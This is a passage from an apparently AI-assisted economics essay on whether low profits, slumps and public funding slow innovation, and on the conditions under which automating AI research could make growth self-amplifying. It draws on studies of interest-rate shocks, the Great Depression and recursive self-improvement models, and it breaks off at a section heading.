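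Some of these profits come from the AI boom itself. *A golden age of corporate profits* (Phillips, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that companies supplying AI infrastructure would account for more than half of the growth in large American companies' third-quarter earnings. When one company buys chips, the seller records a profit immediately, while the buyer spreads the cost over several years. Profits could therefore fall quickly if the buying stopped.

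The profit squeeze after 1965 also offers a rough test of whether low profits hold back research. The number of American researchers kept rising even as the rate of profit halved. Public money paid for some of this work, so the rise does not show that firms ignored their profits when deciding how much research to fund.

### Flying cars and a "saviour technology"

Low profitability might change which technologies investors choose even if it does not reduce research overall. In *Of Flying Cars and the Declining Rate of Profit*, the anthropologist Graeber (2012) describes the disappointment of people who grew up between the 1950s and 1980s expecting a future that never came. Graeber blames a shift in investment, beginning in the 1970s, away from technologies that might have made a different kind of society possible and towards those that "furthered labor discipline and control".

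Graeber's argument is hard to test, because nobody can observe the inventions that different investments would have produced. Flying cars may simply be too expensive or dangerous. The argument also gives little reason to expect a shortage of money for AI, since the investors he describes would want software that can supervise or replace workers.

*What They Don't Teach You about Artificial Intelligence at Business School* (Naudé, 2024) presents AI as a product of stagnation. Firms need growing sales to pay interest and dividends, so they keep looking for new markets. Naudé argued that the digital economy was running out of easy profits by about 2009, and that technology companies promoted AI as a "hoped-for saviour technology". He thought AI would disappoint them because it was weak, used too much energy and was running short of data. He saw signs of another "AI winter", a collapse in funding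 and interest like that of the 1970s, and expected the companies to turn to military contracts instead.

Later developments have undermined Naudé's claim that AI was weak. Naudé supported it with a remark, already five years old at the time, that the smartest systems had less common sense than a house cat. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in theoretical computer science open since the late 1970s. Naudé also quoted an analyst who said most people who tried ChatGPT had not come back, but OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026.

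Whether Naudé is right about diminishing returns depends partly on how returns are defined. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of AI ability. The best score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat that trend in November 2026. Progress has therefore not stalled, but developers have spent far more to achieve it. Each improvement may still cost more than the last, as it did with computer chips, and energy could become a limit.

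Naudé may be right that poor prospects elsewhere pushed money into AI. If so, stagnation helped to fund the technology.

### A low average and a promising project

Investors choose between particular projects, so a low average rate of profit need not deter them from a good one. Suppose a project costs 100 and has a one-in-five chance of paying 1,500 after ten years, and otherwise pays nothing. The expected payment is 300, a return of 11.6% a year. If investors require no extra return for risk, they will turn the project down when they can earn 12% elsewhere, but accept it when they can earn only 6%. At 6%, the project would stay worthwhile until the payment for success fell by 40%, to about 900.

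Low average profits could still hurt such a project. The Bureau of Economic Analysis notes in *Corporate Profits* (2026) that profits provide much of the funding for investment, so a company with a good idea may have to borrow or sell shares if its other business earns little. Its customers may also have less to spend, which would lower the project's expected revenue. The danger is greatest when the project needs so much money that outside investors cannot easily make up for the missing profits.

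The average is also a poor guide to the profits of the companies most able to pay for research. Baker reports that between 2019 and the second quarter of 2026, profits from computers and electronic products quadrupled, while profits from food processing grew more slowly than GDP.

The effect of a fall in profits also depends on its cause. Tully expects competition and demands for higher wages to bring down the American profit share. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, for example, are developing much cheaper alternatives to the chips they buy from Nvidia. If they succeed, Nvidia's profits may shrink, but AI research will cost less.

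## What slumps and public money have done to innovation

American companies had years to adjust to the fall in profits after the mid-1960s, but a slump gives them little time. The effect of a slump on innovation is hard to measure because innovation and the economy affect each other. Central banks also tend to raise interest rates when business is good, so simply comparing years could make high rates appear to help research.

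To get round this, *Monetary Policy and Innovation* (Ma and Zimmermann, 2023) uses only the changes in American interest rates that economic conditions at the time do not explain. If the Federal Reserve would normally have raised rates by half a point in the circumstances but raised them by a full point, the extra half point counts as a shock. The paper estimates what happened to innovation after the shocks that occurred from 1969 to 2007. The table gives the results for an unexpected rise of one percentage point. Venture capital is money that investors put into young, risky companies in exchange for part ownership.

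| Measure | Largest fall | Time after the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in intellectual property, including research | about 1% | within 2 years |
| Research spending by listed companies | about 3% | 2–3 years |
| Venture capital investment | about 25% | 1–3 years |
| Patents in important technologies | up to 9% | 3–4 years |
| Index of patents weighted by economic value | up to 9% | 2–3 years |

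The important technologies are about 300, such as cloud computing and electric vehicles, that emerged after 1976 and that companies later discussed often with investors. Patents in other technologies fell by about half as much, and the total number of patents showed no clear response. Ma and Zimmermann suggest that patents in important technologies partly reflect companies adopting something new, while the total includes many refinements of old products. If they are right, higher interest rates delay the use of new technology more than they reduce invention.

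Weak demand and scarce funding both seem to reduce innovation during slumps. Large listed companies usually have enough cash for research, yet their patents fell too, which suggests they cut research because they expected lower sales. Patents also fell more in industries more sensitive to booms and slumps. This supports the assumption behind stagnation traps that firms do less research when they expect to sell less. But venture investors also cut funding for start-ups that were still developing their first product and had no sales yet, probably because the investors had become less willing to take risks.

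### How much output a slump costs later

Ma and Zimmermann calculate that a one-percentage-point rise in interest rates could leave output 1% lower, and total factor productivity 0.5% lower, about five years after innovation falls. They infer these losses from earlier research on the index of patent values, assuming that a fall in innovation caused by interest rates does as much harm as any other fall of the same size.

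A second calculation gives a larger loss. Research spending is about 2.5% of GDP and venture capital about 0.75%, so a 2% cut in research spending and a 25% cut in venture capital remove funds worth about 0.24% of GDP. Many studies estimate that a dollar spent on innovation eventually benefits society by about ten dollars, which would make the loss more than 2% of output. Nearly four fifths of this loss comes from the fall in venture capital, which is imprecisely estimated. The projects that investors drop first may also be worth less than average.

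Òscar Jordà, Sanjay Singh and Alan Taylor, whom Ma and Zimmermann cite, find a much larger effect in countries that tie their currency to another country's and so have to follow that country's interest rates whatever the state of their own economy. A one-point rise in rates left output 5% lower after eight years, though this includes every way interest rates affect output. In separate work, Changseok Ma finds that interest rate cuts raise patenting and, in the long run, productivity.

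An economy growing by 2% a year takes six months to grow by 1% and about two and a half years to grow by 5%, so these estimates describe fairly short delays. According to NBER's *Monetary Policy, Interest Rates, and Innovation Spending* (2023), the index of patent values had almost recovered six years after a rate rise. The recovery does not replace the patents missed in between, so repeated slumps could add up to a longer delay. But unexpected rate cuts seem to raise innovation by about as much as unexpected rises reduce it.

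The evidence covers ordinary changes in interest rates and ends before the 2008 financial crisis. A deep slump could do more harm than scaling up these figures would predict, for instance by closing laboratories or driving researchers into other work.

### Venture capital after 2022

Venture funding grew by about 20% a year during the decade of low interest rates before 2022, according to Chicago Booth's *How High Interest Rates Harm Innovation*. When rates rose that year, it began to fall by about 30% a year. By mid-2023 it had fallen in every major industry, while research spending in the national accounts was still growing. Some of the lost funding had been excessive, since investors had overvalued many start-ups before the downturn.

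Funding for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, rose in 2023, but most of the increase came from Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI. AI funding escaped the fall mainly because one large company had a reason to invest and could draw on profits from its existing business. The increase did not show that venture investors in general had stopped worrying about interest rates.

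A fall in venture capital matters more than its small share of GDP suggests. Howell, Lerner and colleagues find in *How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation?* that venture-backed companies file better and more economically important patents than others, and that the venture-backed companies' innovation falls more in downturns. Ma and Zimmermann cite research by Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf showing that venture investors back riskier but more innovative companies in booms. A slump therefore cuts funding for some promising experiments as well as for bad investments.

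### Inventors in the Great Depression

In the early twentieth century, most American patents came from people who worked for themselves. They filed 227,000 patents in the 1920s but only 133,000 in the 1930s, while patents filed by companies rose from 156,000 to 172,000. The total fell by a fifth. These figures do not show that the Depression caused these changes, because technology was also becoming more complex and expensive, which favoured companies with laboratories.

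Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti (2022), in *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation*, separate the two causes by comparing counties within the same state. They count a county as hard hit if at least one of its banks suspended business between 1930 and 1933, which was true of 71% of counties. Before 1930, independent inventors' patents followed similar trends in both groups. Afterwards, these patents fell 13% more in the hard-hit counties, and the gap lasted 70 years.

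Banks rarely lent to independent inventors directly. Inventors relied on their own savings and on wealthy people nearby, whom local bankers often helped them meet. Of 114 early investors in a sample of technology companies from around 1920, two thirds lived in the same city as the company's headquarters. When banks failed, investors lost money and inventors lost a way to meet them. Babina and colleagues find a similar fall in patents where farmland prices dropped most, but not where retail sales fell most or unemployment was highest.

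Demand may still have mattered. Inventors sold their patents to buyers across a region or the whole country, so sales in their own county had little effect on these inventors. Comparing counties can therefore detect a local shortage of funding, but not a national fall in demand that affected inventors in every county. The comparison is good evidence that lost funding can do lasting harm, but it provides almost no evidence for or against a stagnation trap.

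Large companies in the hard-hit counties filed about 6.4% more patents than if they had followed the trend in other counties, while new companies filed 3.4% fewer. Young and inexperienced inventors cut back most when working alone, but they accounted for much of the increase at large companies. Babina and colleagues infer that these companies hired people who could no longer afford to invent on their own.

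The lost patents were also mostly minor ones. Relative to other counties, hard-hit counties produced fewer independent patents, but the total number of later citations to those patents stayed about the same. In Cook County, which includes Chicago, patents fell by 29% between the 1920s and the 1930s, while later citations to its patents rose by 34%. The drop in patents therefore overstates how much useful invention the Depression destroyed, although citations are an imperfect measure of value and can't be counted for inventions that were never made.

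Ramana Nanda and Tom Nicholas found that bank distress reduced innovation at companies with research laboratories, mainly in industries that needed a lot of outside capital. The national effect was smaller because many laboratories were in places with healthier banks or in industries that needed less outside funding. A modern banking crisis might affect more companies, since investors and lenders now operate nationally and internationally.

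### Why productivity rose in the 1930s

The economic historian Alexander Field (2003) argues in *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* that the Depression years were the most technologically progressive in American history. He bases this on total factor productivity, which he measures between years when the economy was near a peak. Idle factories lower this measure during a slump, so measuring from the bottom of a slump would make technology appear to improve faster than it did.

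John Kendrick, who compiled much of the data, used 1937 as the peak and found slower productivity growth than in the 1920s. Field points out that 14.3% of the labour force was still out of work in 1937, compared with 3.2% in 1929. He instead uses 1941, when unemployment was 9.9%. Military spending had begun to rise by then, but it was only about 5% of national output. The table shows annual productivity growth outside farming, using Kendrick's figures and an earlier set from Robert Solow.

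| Period | Kendrick's data | Solow's data |
|---|---|---|
| 1919–1929 | 2.02% | 0.78% |
| 1929–1941 | 2.31% | 2.36% |
| 1941–1948 | 1.29% | 0.89% |

Productivity growth of 2.31% a year over 12 years means about 32% more output from the same labour and capital. Field (2026), in *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle*, now puts the rate at almost 3%, which would mean about 40% more. Businesses used hardly any more labour or capital in 1941 than in 1929, so nearly all the growth in their output came from higher productivity.

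It is less certain that these years set a record than that productivity grew quickly. In Kendrick's data, productivity grew only 0.29 percentage points a year faster than in the 1920s, and choosing a different peak reverses the ranking. But even matching the 1920s would be remarkable during the worst slump in American history.

Field attributes the growth to advances in many industries at once. Factories finished replacing steam-driven shafts and belts with electric motors, which let them arrange machines more efficiently. Chemical companies developed nylon and Teflon. Governments built roads, bridges and airports, which made transport and distribution more productive. Some of this progress came from techniques that businesses had not fully used by 1929. Some new inventions, such as television, had most of their economic effect after the war.

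Research employment at American manufacturers grew through the Depression, from 6,274 people in 1927 to 10,918 in 1933 and 27,777 in 1940. This counts against the view that weak demand always reduces research. However, corporate laboratories were still fairly new, and the companies that relied on them most, including DuPont and General Electric, were profitable again well before the war. Research might have grown even faster without the Depression. It also started from such a small base that a similar increase would be much harder in a modern slump.

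The Depression seems to have caused little of this progress. Field thinks advances in chemicals, aviation and electrical machinery were largely independent of it. He makes a partial exception for the railways, where a shortage of money for new equipment pushed managers to organise their existing trains and track better. Railway productivity grew by 2.9% a year, up from 1.6% in the 1920s. Better organisation is useful, but it is a poor substitute for research that needs expensive equipment.

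### Objections to Field's account

Robert Gordon once agreed that productivity grew fastest between 1928 and 1950, but later adjusted his figures. He reasoned that firms had kept old buildings and machines in use for longer during the Depression and the war, so they had more capital than official statistics showed, and less of the growth could be credited to technology. After this and other adjustments, he estimated that productivity grew by 1.05% a year in 1928–1950 and 1.13% in 1950–1964.

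Field replies that worn-out machines do less work than new ones, so counting them at full value exaggerates how much capital firms had. This is fair, but it doesn't show how large the adjustment should be. With Gordon's revised figures, the period would no longer hold the record for productivity growth, but its growth would still be almost as fast as during the post-war boom.

Claudia Goldin suggests another explanation, that firms laid off their least skilled workers first, which raised average output per hour without any improvement in technology. Field answers that most of these people had jobs again by 1941. That answer is incomplete, since unemployment was still three times as high as in 1929. But idle equipment would have lowered measured productivity in 1941, so the remaining slack could bias the result in either direction.

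The closure of inefficient factories could have had a similar effect. Timothy Bresnahan and Daniel Raff found that the Depression drove out the least productive car plants. Field accepts that this contributed to the rise in productivity, but thinks much of the gain would have disappeared as demand recovered and weaker plants reopened. Plant closures also cannot explain the progress in electricity supply, where productivity grew by 5.6% a year, more than twice as fast as in the 1920s.

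Productivity could grow fast in the 1930s while patents fell because inventions can take decades to affect productivity. A factory that installed electric motors in 1935 used an invention from decades earlier, while a patent filed that year might not affect productivity until the 1950s. A slump could therefore reduce invention without slowing productivity until much later. Field reports figures from Moses Abramovitz and Paul David in which productivity grew by 1.54% a year in 1929–1948 and by 1.31% in 1948–1966. This small slowdown is consistent with some lost invention but shows no sign of a collapse.

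Ma and Zimmermann note that American electrification also continued through the financial panics of 1893 and 1907, and that computing advanced despite the high inflation and interest rates of the 1970s and 1980s. They suggest that economic conditions affect the pace of ordinary innovation but may not stop a technological revolution, although they do not test this. They cite only technologies that succeeded, so the examples show that a major technology can survive a slump, but not how often a slump stops one.

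### When the government pays

Public money can keep research going when the expected profit is too low to justify it. In the earlier example, a slump that cut an innovation's yearly profit from 100 to 80 reduced its value to 400, below its cost of 500. A government could pay 100 of the cost, or it could buy enough of the finished product to bring the yearly profit back to 100. A grant helps a company that lacks the money to start, but the government pays even if the research fails. With a promised purchase, the government pays only for a working product, but the company has to find the money for the research first.

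During the Second World War, the US government's Office of Scientific Research and Development paid companies and universities to work on military problems. Most of this research did not depend on what consumers would buy. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) use data on all the inventions the office funded to trace the effects on the places and technologies that received the money. They find that the funding created clusters of high-technology industry across the country, with more new companies and more jobs. The effects lasted until at least the 1970s. NBER's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020) adds that patenting surged during the war.

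Temporary funding can thus have effects that last decades after it ends, as the temporary loss of funding did in the counties where banks failed. Once researchers, suppliers and investors have gathered in one place, newcomers have a reason to join them. But some of the companies and jobs in the funded places might otherwise have appeared elsewhere, so the growth of these clusters overstates the gain to the whole country.

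The war did much less for productivity at the time. Field reports that manufacturing productivity fell sharply between 1941 and 1945 because factories switched to unfamiliar products and often ran short of materials. Much of what they learned was of little use once they stopped making bombers and warships. So public money spent in an emergency can increase invention while the emergency delays the adoption of better methods in the rest of the economy.

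The government also influenced which technologies advanced. Gross and Sampat find that wartime funding permanently shifted American innovation towards the fields it had supported. Such a shift helps a technology that the state wants and hurts one that competes with it for researchers. A slump followed by heavy military spending might speed up some technologies and delay others, even if total research stayed the same.

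Government purchases can support a new technology until it is cheap enough for commercial buyers, as happened with early computer chips. In the early 1960s, the American missile and space programmes bought nearly all the integrated circuits produced, at prices few commercial customers would have paid. These orders gave manufacturers a reason to build factories and improve their methods. As costs fell, makers of computers and other civilian equipment started buying chips too, and by the end of the decade they were the larger market.

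Public money supported innovation less directly in the 1930s, because most of it went into construction instead of research. The value of American streets and highways rose from the equivalent of 6.5% of the private capital stock in 1929 to 10.7% in 1941. Field argues that these roads made lorries, shops and new housing more productive. Such spending can speed up the adoption of existing inventions, but it does little to help a company that cannot pay its researchers.

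Replacing the research funds lost in an ordinary downturn would be fairly cheap. By Ma and Zimmermann's figures, a one-percentage-point rise in interest rates removes funds worth about 0.24% of GDP. Raising taxes to replace them would undo part of the benefit. Ma and Zimmermann find that a tax increase of 1% of GDP reduces venture investment by about 25%, so an increase of 0.24% of GDP would reduce it by about 6% if the effect is proportional. Borrowing would avoid that loss, at least at first.

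Choosing the right projects would probably be harder than finding the money. Ma and Zimmermann warn that governments may struggle to decide which innovations to subsidise and to adjust the support as conditions change. The wartime research office had urgent and fairly clear military goals, but a government trying to replace venture capital would have to choose among thousands of young companies, most of which would fail even in good times.

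## Whether automated research would make growth self-amplifying

Growth accelerated in earlier centuries while extra output led to more inventors, and it stopped accelerating once that was no longer true. Public money can keep researchers employed through a slump, but it cannot quickly produce more of them. An economy could, however, use its own output to build more machines that do research. If output doubles and the share spent on these machines stays the same, the number of automated researchers can double too.

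Machines that only copy themselves would not make growth self-amplifying. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) describes full automation of production as a state in which machines can self-replicate. If each machine built one more machine every year, the number of machines would double every year, which is extremely fast growth but at a constant percentage rate. For the rate to rise, machines would also have to improve technology fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of discovery.

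In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) work out how much automation explosive growth would require. They define explosive growth as growth whose rate keeps rising, whereas Davidson's earlier report defined it as growth above 30% a year. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, published in World Commerce Review, they write that each dollar spent on running AI must eventually return more than a dollar of output for growth to become explosive.

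### Why today's economy falls short

A weak form of the loop exists already, because laboratories use microscopes and computers as well as people. Suppose technology improves by 1%:

1. Output rises by 1%.
2. Firms invest part of the gain in equipment, which raises output further. If a, capital's share of income, is 0.4, output and equipment both end up 1 / (1 − 0.4), or about 1.67%, higher.
3. Laboratories also have 1.67% more equipment. If 1% more equipment produces 0.1% more research, research rises by 0.17%.
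4. With β at 3.1, the high estimate of how fast research gets harder, technology needs 3.1% more research to keep growing at the same rate.

The loop supplies about a twentieth of the research it needs, and a growing number of researchers has had to supply the rest. For growth to amplify itself, the 0.1 in step 3 would have to be larger than:

β × (1 − a) = 3.1 × 0.6 = 1.86

Lowering β to 0.5, which fits the evidence from patents better, reduces the threshold to 0.3, but that is still three times too high.

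### How much automation would be enough

AI could do some of the work that now needs people. The amount it can do depends on how many machines run it and on how good the hardware and software are:

AI labour = machines × hardware quality × software quality

Let f stand for the share of a given kind of work that AI does. If AI labour rises by 1%, it leads to further AI labour in four ways:

- Research on software rises by fS%, so software improves by fS/βS%.
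- Research on hardware rises by fH%, so hardware improves by fH/βH%.
- Other research improves technology in general by fA/βA%. This raises output, and once firms have invested part of the gain, they have fA/((1 − a) × βA)% more machines.
- AI also does a share fY of the work of producing goods and services. Output rises, and after investment there are fY% more machines.

Growth is self-amplifying if the original 1% leads to more than another 1%:

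fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1 − a) × βA) > 1

The software and hardware terms make up the technological feedback loop, and the other two make up the economic feedback loop. In the estimates Davidson and colleagues use, the four kinds of work have very different weights.

| Work that AI does | β | Weight in the sum | Share AI must exceed if it does no other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing goods and services | none | 1 | 100% |
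| Software research | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Hardware research | 0.2 | 5 | 20% |
| Other research | 3.1 | 0.54 | 186%, which is impossible |

If AI did the same share of all four, the threshold would be 1 / 7.54, or about 13%. For software and hardware research together, it would be 17%.

These thresholds are low mainly because the low β for computer chips (βH) gives hardware research its weight of five. If βH were 0.4 instead of 0.2, the thresholds would rise to 20% for all four kinds of work, 29% for software and hardware research, and 40% for hardware research alone. Nobody knows whether βH will stay this low as transistors approach the size of atoms.

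Crossing a threshold would not make growth fast. If AI did 14% of all four kinds of work, the sum would be 1.06, and growth would accelerate so slowly that it might look exponential for decades. Growth speeds up by itself if the sum exceeds 1, and the size of the margin has a large effect on how soon anyone would notice.

In a simulation based on recent trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues suppose that AI does all software research and 5% of everything else. The sum is then:

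0.05 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.03 = 1.33

In the simulation, output becomes infinite within six years. As with Roodman's infinite dates, this is best read as a sign of very rapid growth until something outside the model interferes. The six-year figure depends on complete automation of software research, and the simulation does not show when that will happen. Automating software research alone would bring the sum to exactly 1, which means steady growth. The small amount of automation elsewhere pushes the sum above 1, so growth accelerates.

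Automation of software research is well under way. Anthropic's AI systems completed 1% of its research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August, according to company figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). If AI did 26% of all software research, it would need to do about 15% of hardware research to bring the sum to 1. One company's count of its own tasks is a rough guide to fS, since the remaining tasks may be the hardest.

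The formula also assumes that plentiful AI work can partly substitute for scarce human work. If some tasks are hard to automate and limit overall progress, automating a fixed share of tasks is not enough for self-amplifying growth. Davidson and colleagues find that the result still holds if AI keeps taking over further tasks fast enough.

### What low investment would do

The saving rate, the share of output that an economy invests, does not appear in the condition. This matters a great deal for the question of stagnation. Investment determines how fast the number of machines grows:

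growth rate of machines = saving rate × output / machines − wear and tear

If the saving rate falls from 20% to 10% and stays there, the economy can at first buy only half as many new machines, and its total number of machines may shrink. But technology keeps improving, so each machine produces more. Once output per machine has doubled, saving 10% buys as much as saving 20% did before. If output per machine rises by 5% a year, the doubling takes about 14 years. A low but steady saving rate therefore delays self-amplifying growth but does not prevent it.

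A saving rate that keeps falling is a greater threat to self-amplifying growth. If it halves every time output per machine doubles, investment per machine stays the same and the economic feedback loop stops. The table applies this to the case Davidson and colleagues simulate.

| Investment | Terms that remain | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| A steady share of output, high or low | all four | 1.33 |
| The same amount every year, enough to replace worn-out machines | software and hardware research | 1.25 |
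| None | software research | 1.00, less the loss of machines |

In the middle row, the number of machines never grows, but old machines are replaced with better ones. The technological loop alone can then keep growth in AI labour accelerating. In the last row, nobody builds new chips, so better chip designs are useless, and the existing machines wear out. Software improves at a steady rate at best, and the loop fails unless the returns to software research are much higher than this calculation assumes.

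The first two rows resemble Benigno and Fornaro's stagnation traps, in which growth is slow but firms keep replacing equipment and doing some research. The last row would require investors to stop funding AI hardware entirely for years. The calculation assumes that the economy can sell whatever it produces, so it cannot show whether weak demand would itself reduce investment.

### A loop in software alone

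A self-amplifying loop that ran entirely on existing machines would depend least on the wider economy. A developer would need money for electricity, staff and repairs, but not for ever more chips. This loop would also be the fastest kind. Chan and colleagues point out that a developer can use better software for research almost immediately, while better hardware takes years because it requires factories and data centres.

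Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a short derivation. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and C the available computing power. If AI does all the research, research labour is C × A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. In the ideas production function, this gives:

growth rate of A = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

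Here δ is a constant, and λ is at most 1 because researchers working in parallel sometimes duplicate effort. Efficiency grows faster and faster if λ is larger than β. Researchers often write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β.

Computing power affects how fast this loop runs but not whether it accelerates. Halving C at most halves the growth rate. Chan and colleagues report Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r for three subfields of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else interfered, full automation would make AI progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half. With half the computing power, reaching that speed would take up to three years. On these assumptions, a funding crisis that left the chips running would cause very little delay.

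Other estimates are closer to the threshold. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates two kinds of progress that Ord's derivation combines. Efficiency is the amount of work AI gets from each unit of computing power, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do. A company needs both, because even with a million copies of a weak AI researcher it would still need people for the tasks that no copy can do, and an AI that can do every task helps little if the company can run only a few copies. Both kinds of progress must therefore have a return above 1.

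Tadepalli estimates the return for capability from METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. This length has doubled every four to seven months. The estimated return is 3.45 for capability (95% range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). When he draws values at random from the plausible ranges, a self-sustaining acceleration follows in 49% of cases. That share is zero in the fifth of cases where efficiency improves most slowly and 85% in the fifth where it improves fastest. The 49% therefore mostly reflects uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves, and better data could raise or lower it substantially.

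The model also leaves out computing power for training and experiments, which may be the main obstacle to a loop on fixed hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. A thousand times as many AI researchers would have to share the same machines for their experiments. Chan and colleagues conclude from limited data that a software loop could not take off if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They do not know whether experiments have to grow this way, because researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small trials.

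Past progress in software may have depended on growth in computing power. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work is discussed in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, found that AI training became about 1.5 times as efficient each year for small models and 2.5 times for the largest. In an extreme case, where better algorithms were useful only on bigger machines, AI would stop improving soon after computing power stopped growing.

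But the causation may run the other way, with developers choosing methods that work well with a lot of computing power because they expected to have ever more of it. They had little reason to look for other methods, and a long shortage of money for chips would give them one. University laboratories, which can't afford the largest training runs, already do some research on methods that need less hardware. A slump might slow AI at first and then redirect software research towards such methods, though nobody has tested how far this would go.

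### Time limits on each round

Even with a return well above 1, progress could not become infinite, because each new AI system takes time to build. Ord calls this the generation time and shows that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero.

Suppose each generation is twice as capable as the last, and the first takes six months to build. If each generation took half as long as the last, infinitely many generations would take only a year, since 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … adds up to 12 months. But if no generation could take less than a month, capability would eventually double every month. Growth could still be faster than exponential if each generation brought a larger improvement than the last, though it would never become infinite.

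Training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, although developers can also improve a model after its main training. Ord expects faster-than-exponential progress to end when developers can no longer shorten the time between model generations. This limit weakens forecasts that progress will become infinite by a particular date, such as the six-year simulation, but it is much less of an obstacle to growth of 30% a year.

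Large numbers of AI researchers may also get in each other's way more than most models allow. In these models, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether there are a thousand or a billion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this is implausible, because a project has only so many parts that people or machines can usefully work on at once. According to the paper, automated research would still probably lead to a technological explosion, but a later one.

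### An estimate for present AI systems

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which the economist Tom Cunningham and eight colleagues published in September 2026, tests whether the software loop already sustains itself. It measures AI by the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which one point is a small step, about the difference between Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

Past data suggest that gaining one more point requires algorithms that are about 15% more efficient. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research effort also roughly tripled, so 15% more efficiency takes about 15% more research. Without extra people or computing power, progress therefore slows down unless each point makes research at least 15% more productive.

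To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Over roughly that period, Anthropic's engineers went from getting no clear benefit from AI to saying it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching 15% per point would have required a more than ninefold gain.

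The 9% is probably too high as an average. Engineers may overestimate how much AI helps them, and a fourfold gain in their own work does not make research as a whole four times as productive, because experiments also need computing power. But the gain per point seems to be rising. If productivity had doubled over only the last four points, the gain would be about 19% per point, which would be enough to pass.

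The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. Published figures for progress in algorithms differ widely, and the table shows what each would imply if research effort still tripled every year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Source of the figure | Required gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Gundlach and colleagues, largest models | 18% |
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 15% |
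| 3.5 times | Whitfill and colleagues | 13% |
| 10 times | Ho, 2026 | 7% |

With the highest figure, the estimated 9% would already be enough. But research effort may have grown faster than the calculation assumes, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues rightly call their result rough. It is reasonable evidence that the loop was not yet sustaining itself, but the gap is small enough that better data could close it.

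Experiments with AI agents give some reason to expect diminishing returns. In one, METR had agents speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, while people kept finding more. If this holds for AI research in general, a company could not keep making progress just by running more copies of the same agent. It would need better agents, and so far human researchers have done much of the work to produce them.

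*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also warns that shortages of power and capital could hold back the computing power that progress has relied on. It argues that AI investment might "run out of GDP". If spending on AI began at 1% of output and doubled every year while the economy grew by 3%, it would exceed total output in about seven years. Unless AI raised economic growth before then, spending on it would have to grow more slowly.

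Until that limit is close, AI companies don't need the economy to grow. The economic feedback loop can work for a single firm as well as for a country, because better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips. Some of that revenue may come from customers who spend less on other things, so the loop could run for years while total output stagnates. A firm's loop can therefore start well before the national one, but it cannot keep growing indefinitely unless the national loop starts too.

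### Simulations in which growth follows population

Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, come to a much more sceptical conclusion. Naudé is the economist who called AI a hoped-for "saviour technology". In the most detailed of their three models, general technology (T) and AI each help the other to advance:

growth rate of T = (AI × R)^0.8 × T^(−3.1)

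growth rate of AI = (T × R)^0.8 × AI^(−0.4)

R is the number of human researchers in each field. The two exponents of 0.8 measure how strongly each technology helps the other, and 3.1 and 0.4 measure how fast research gets harder. Growth settles down if diminishing returns outweigh the mutual help, which they do here:

3.1 × 0.4 = 1.24 > 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

If the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, general technology ends up growing by 1.6% a year and AI by 5.2%. AI can cause a burst of faster growth, which lasts about ten years in one simulation, but afterwards growth depends on population. If the number of researchers falls by 1% a year, the same solution gives rates of −1.6% and −5.2%, which would mean a loss of knowledge. The two equations don't allow negative growth, however, so the more sensible reading is that growth fades towards zero.

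The result follows largely from the model's assumptions about human researchers and AI. AI makes each human researcher more productive but never replaces one, and the economy can't turn higher output into more AI researchers. The model therefore excludes the loop that automation might restore. These assumptions were defensible in January 2024, when Almeida and colleagues considered AI with general human abilities science fiction and noted that no AI had made a fundamental contribution to theory. They are much harder to defend now that AI has written proofs of famous open problems and does a quarter of one developer's research with little supervision.

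The result also depends on the value used for AI. The 0.4 comes from research on computer chips, for which Davidson and colleagues use 0.2. Using 0.2 gives 3.1 × 0.2 = 0.62, just below 0.64, so the same model produces self-amplifying growth even with a constant number of human researchers. Almeida and colleagues conclude that an explosion needs "very specific" values, but their main case is close to those values.

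The simulations are still a useful warning about partial automation. If research continues to need people and their number declines, AI that only makes them more productive may speed up growth for a time but still leave the economy to stagnate, as semi-endogenous growth theory predicts it would without AI.

### Thorstad's objections

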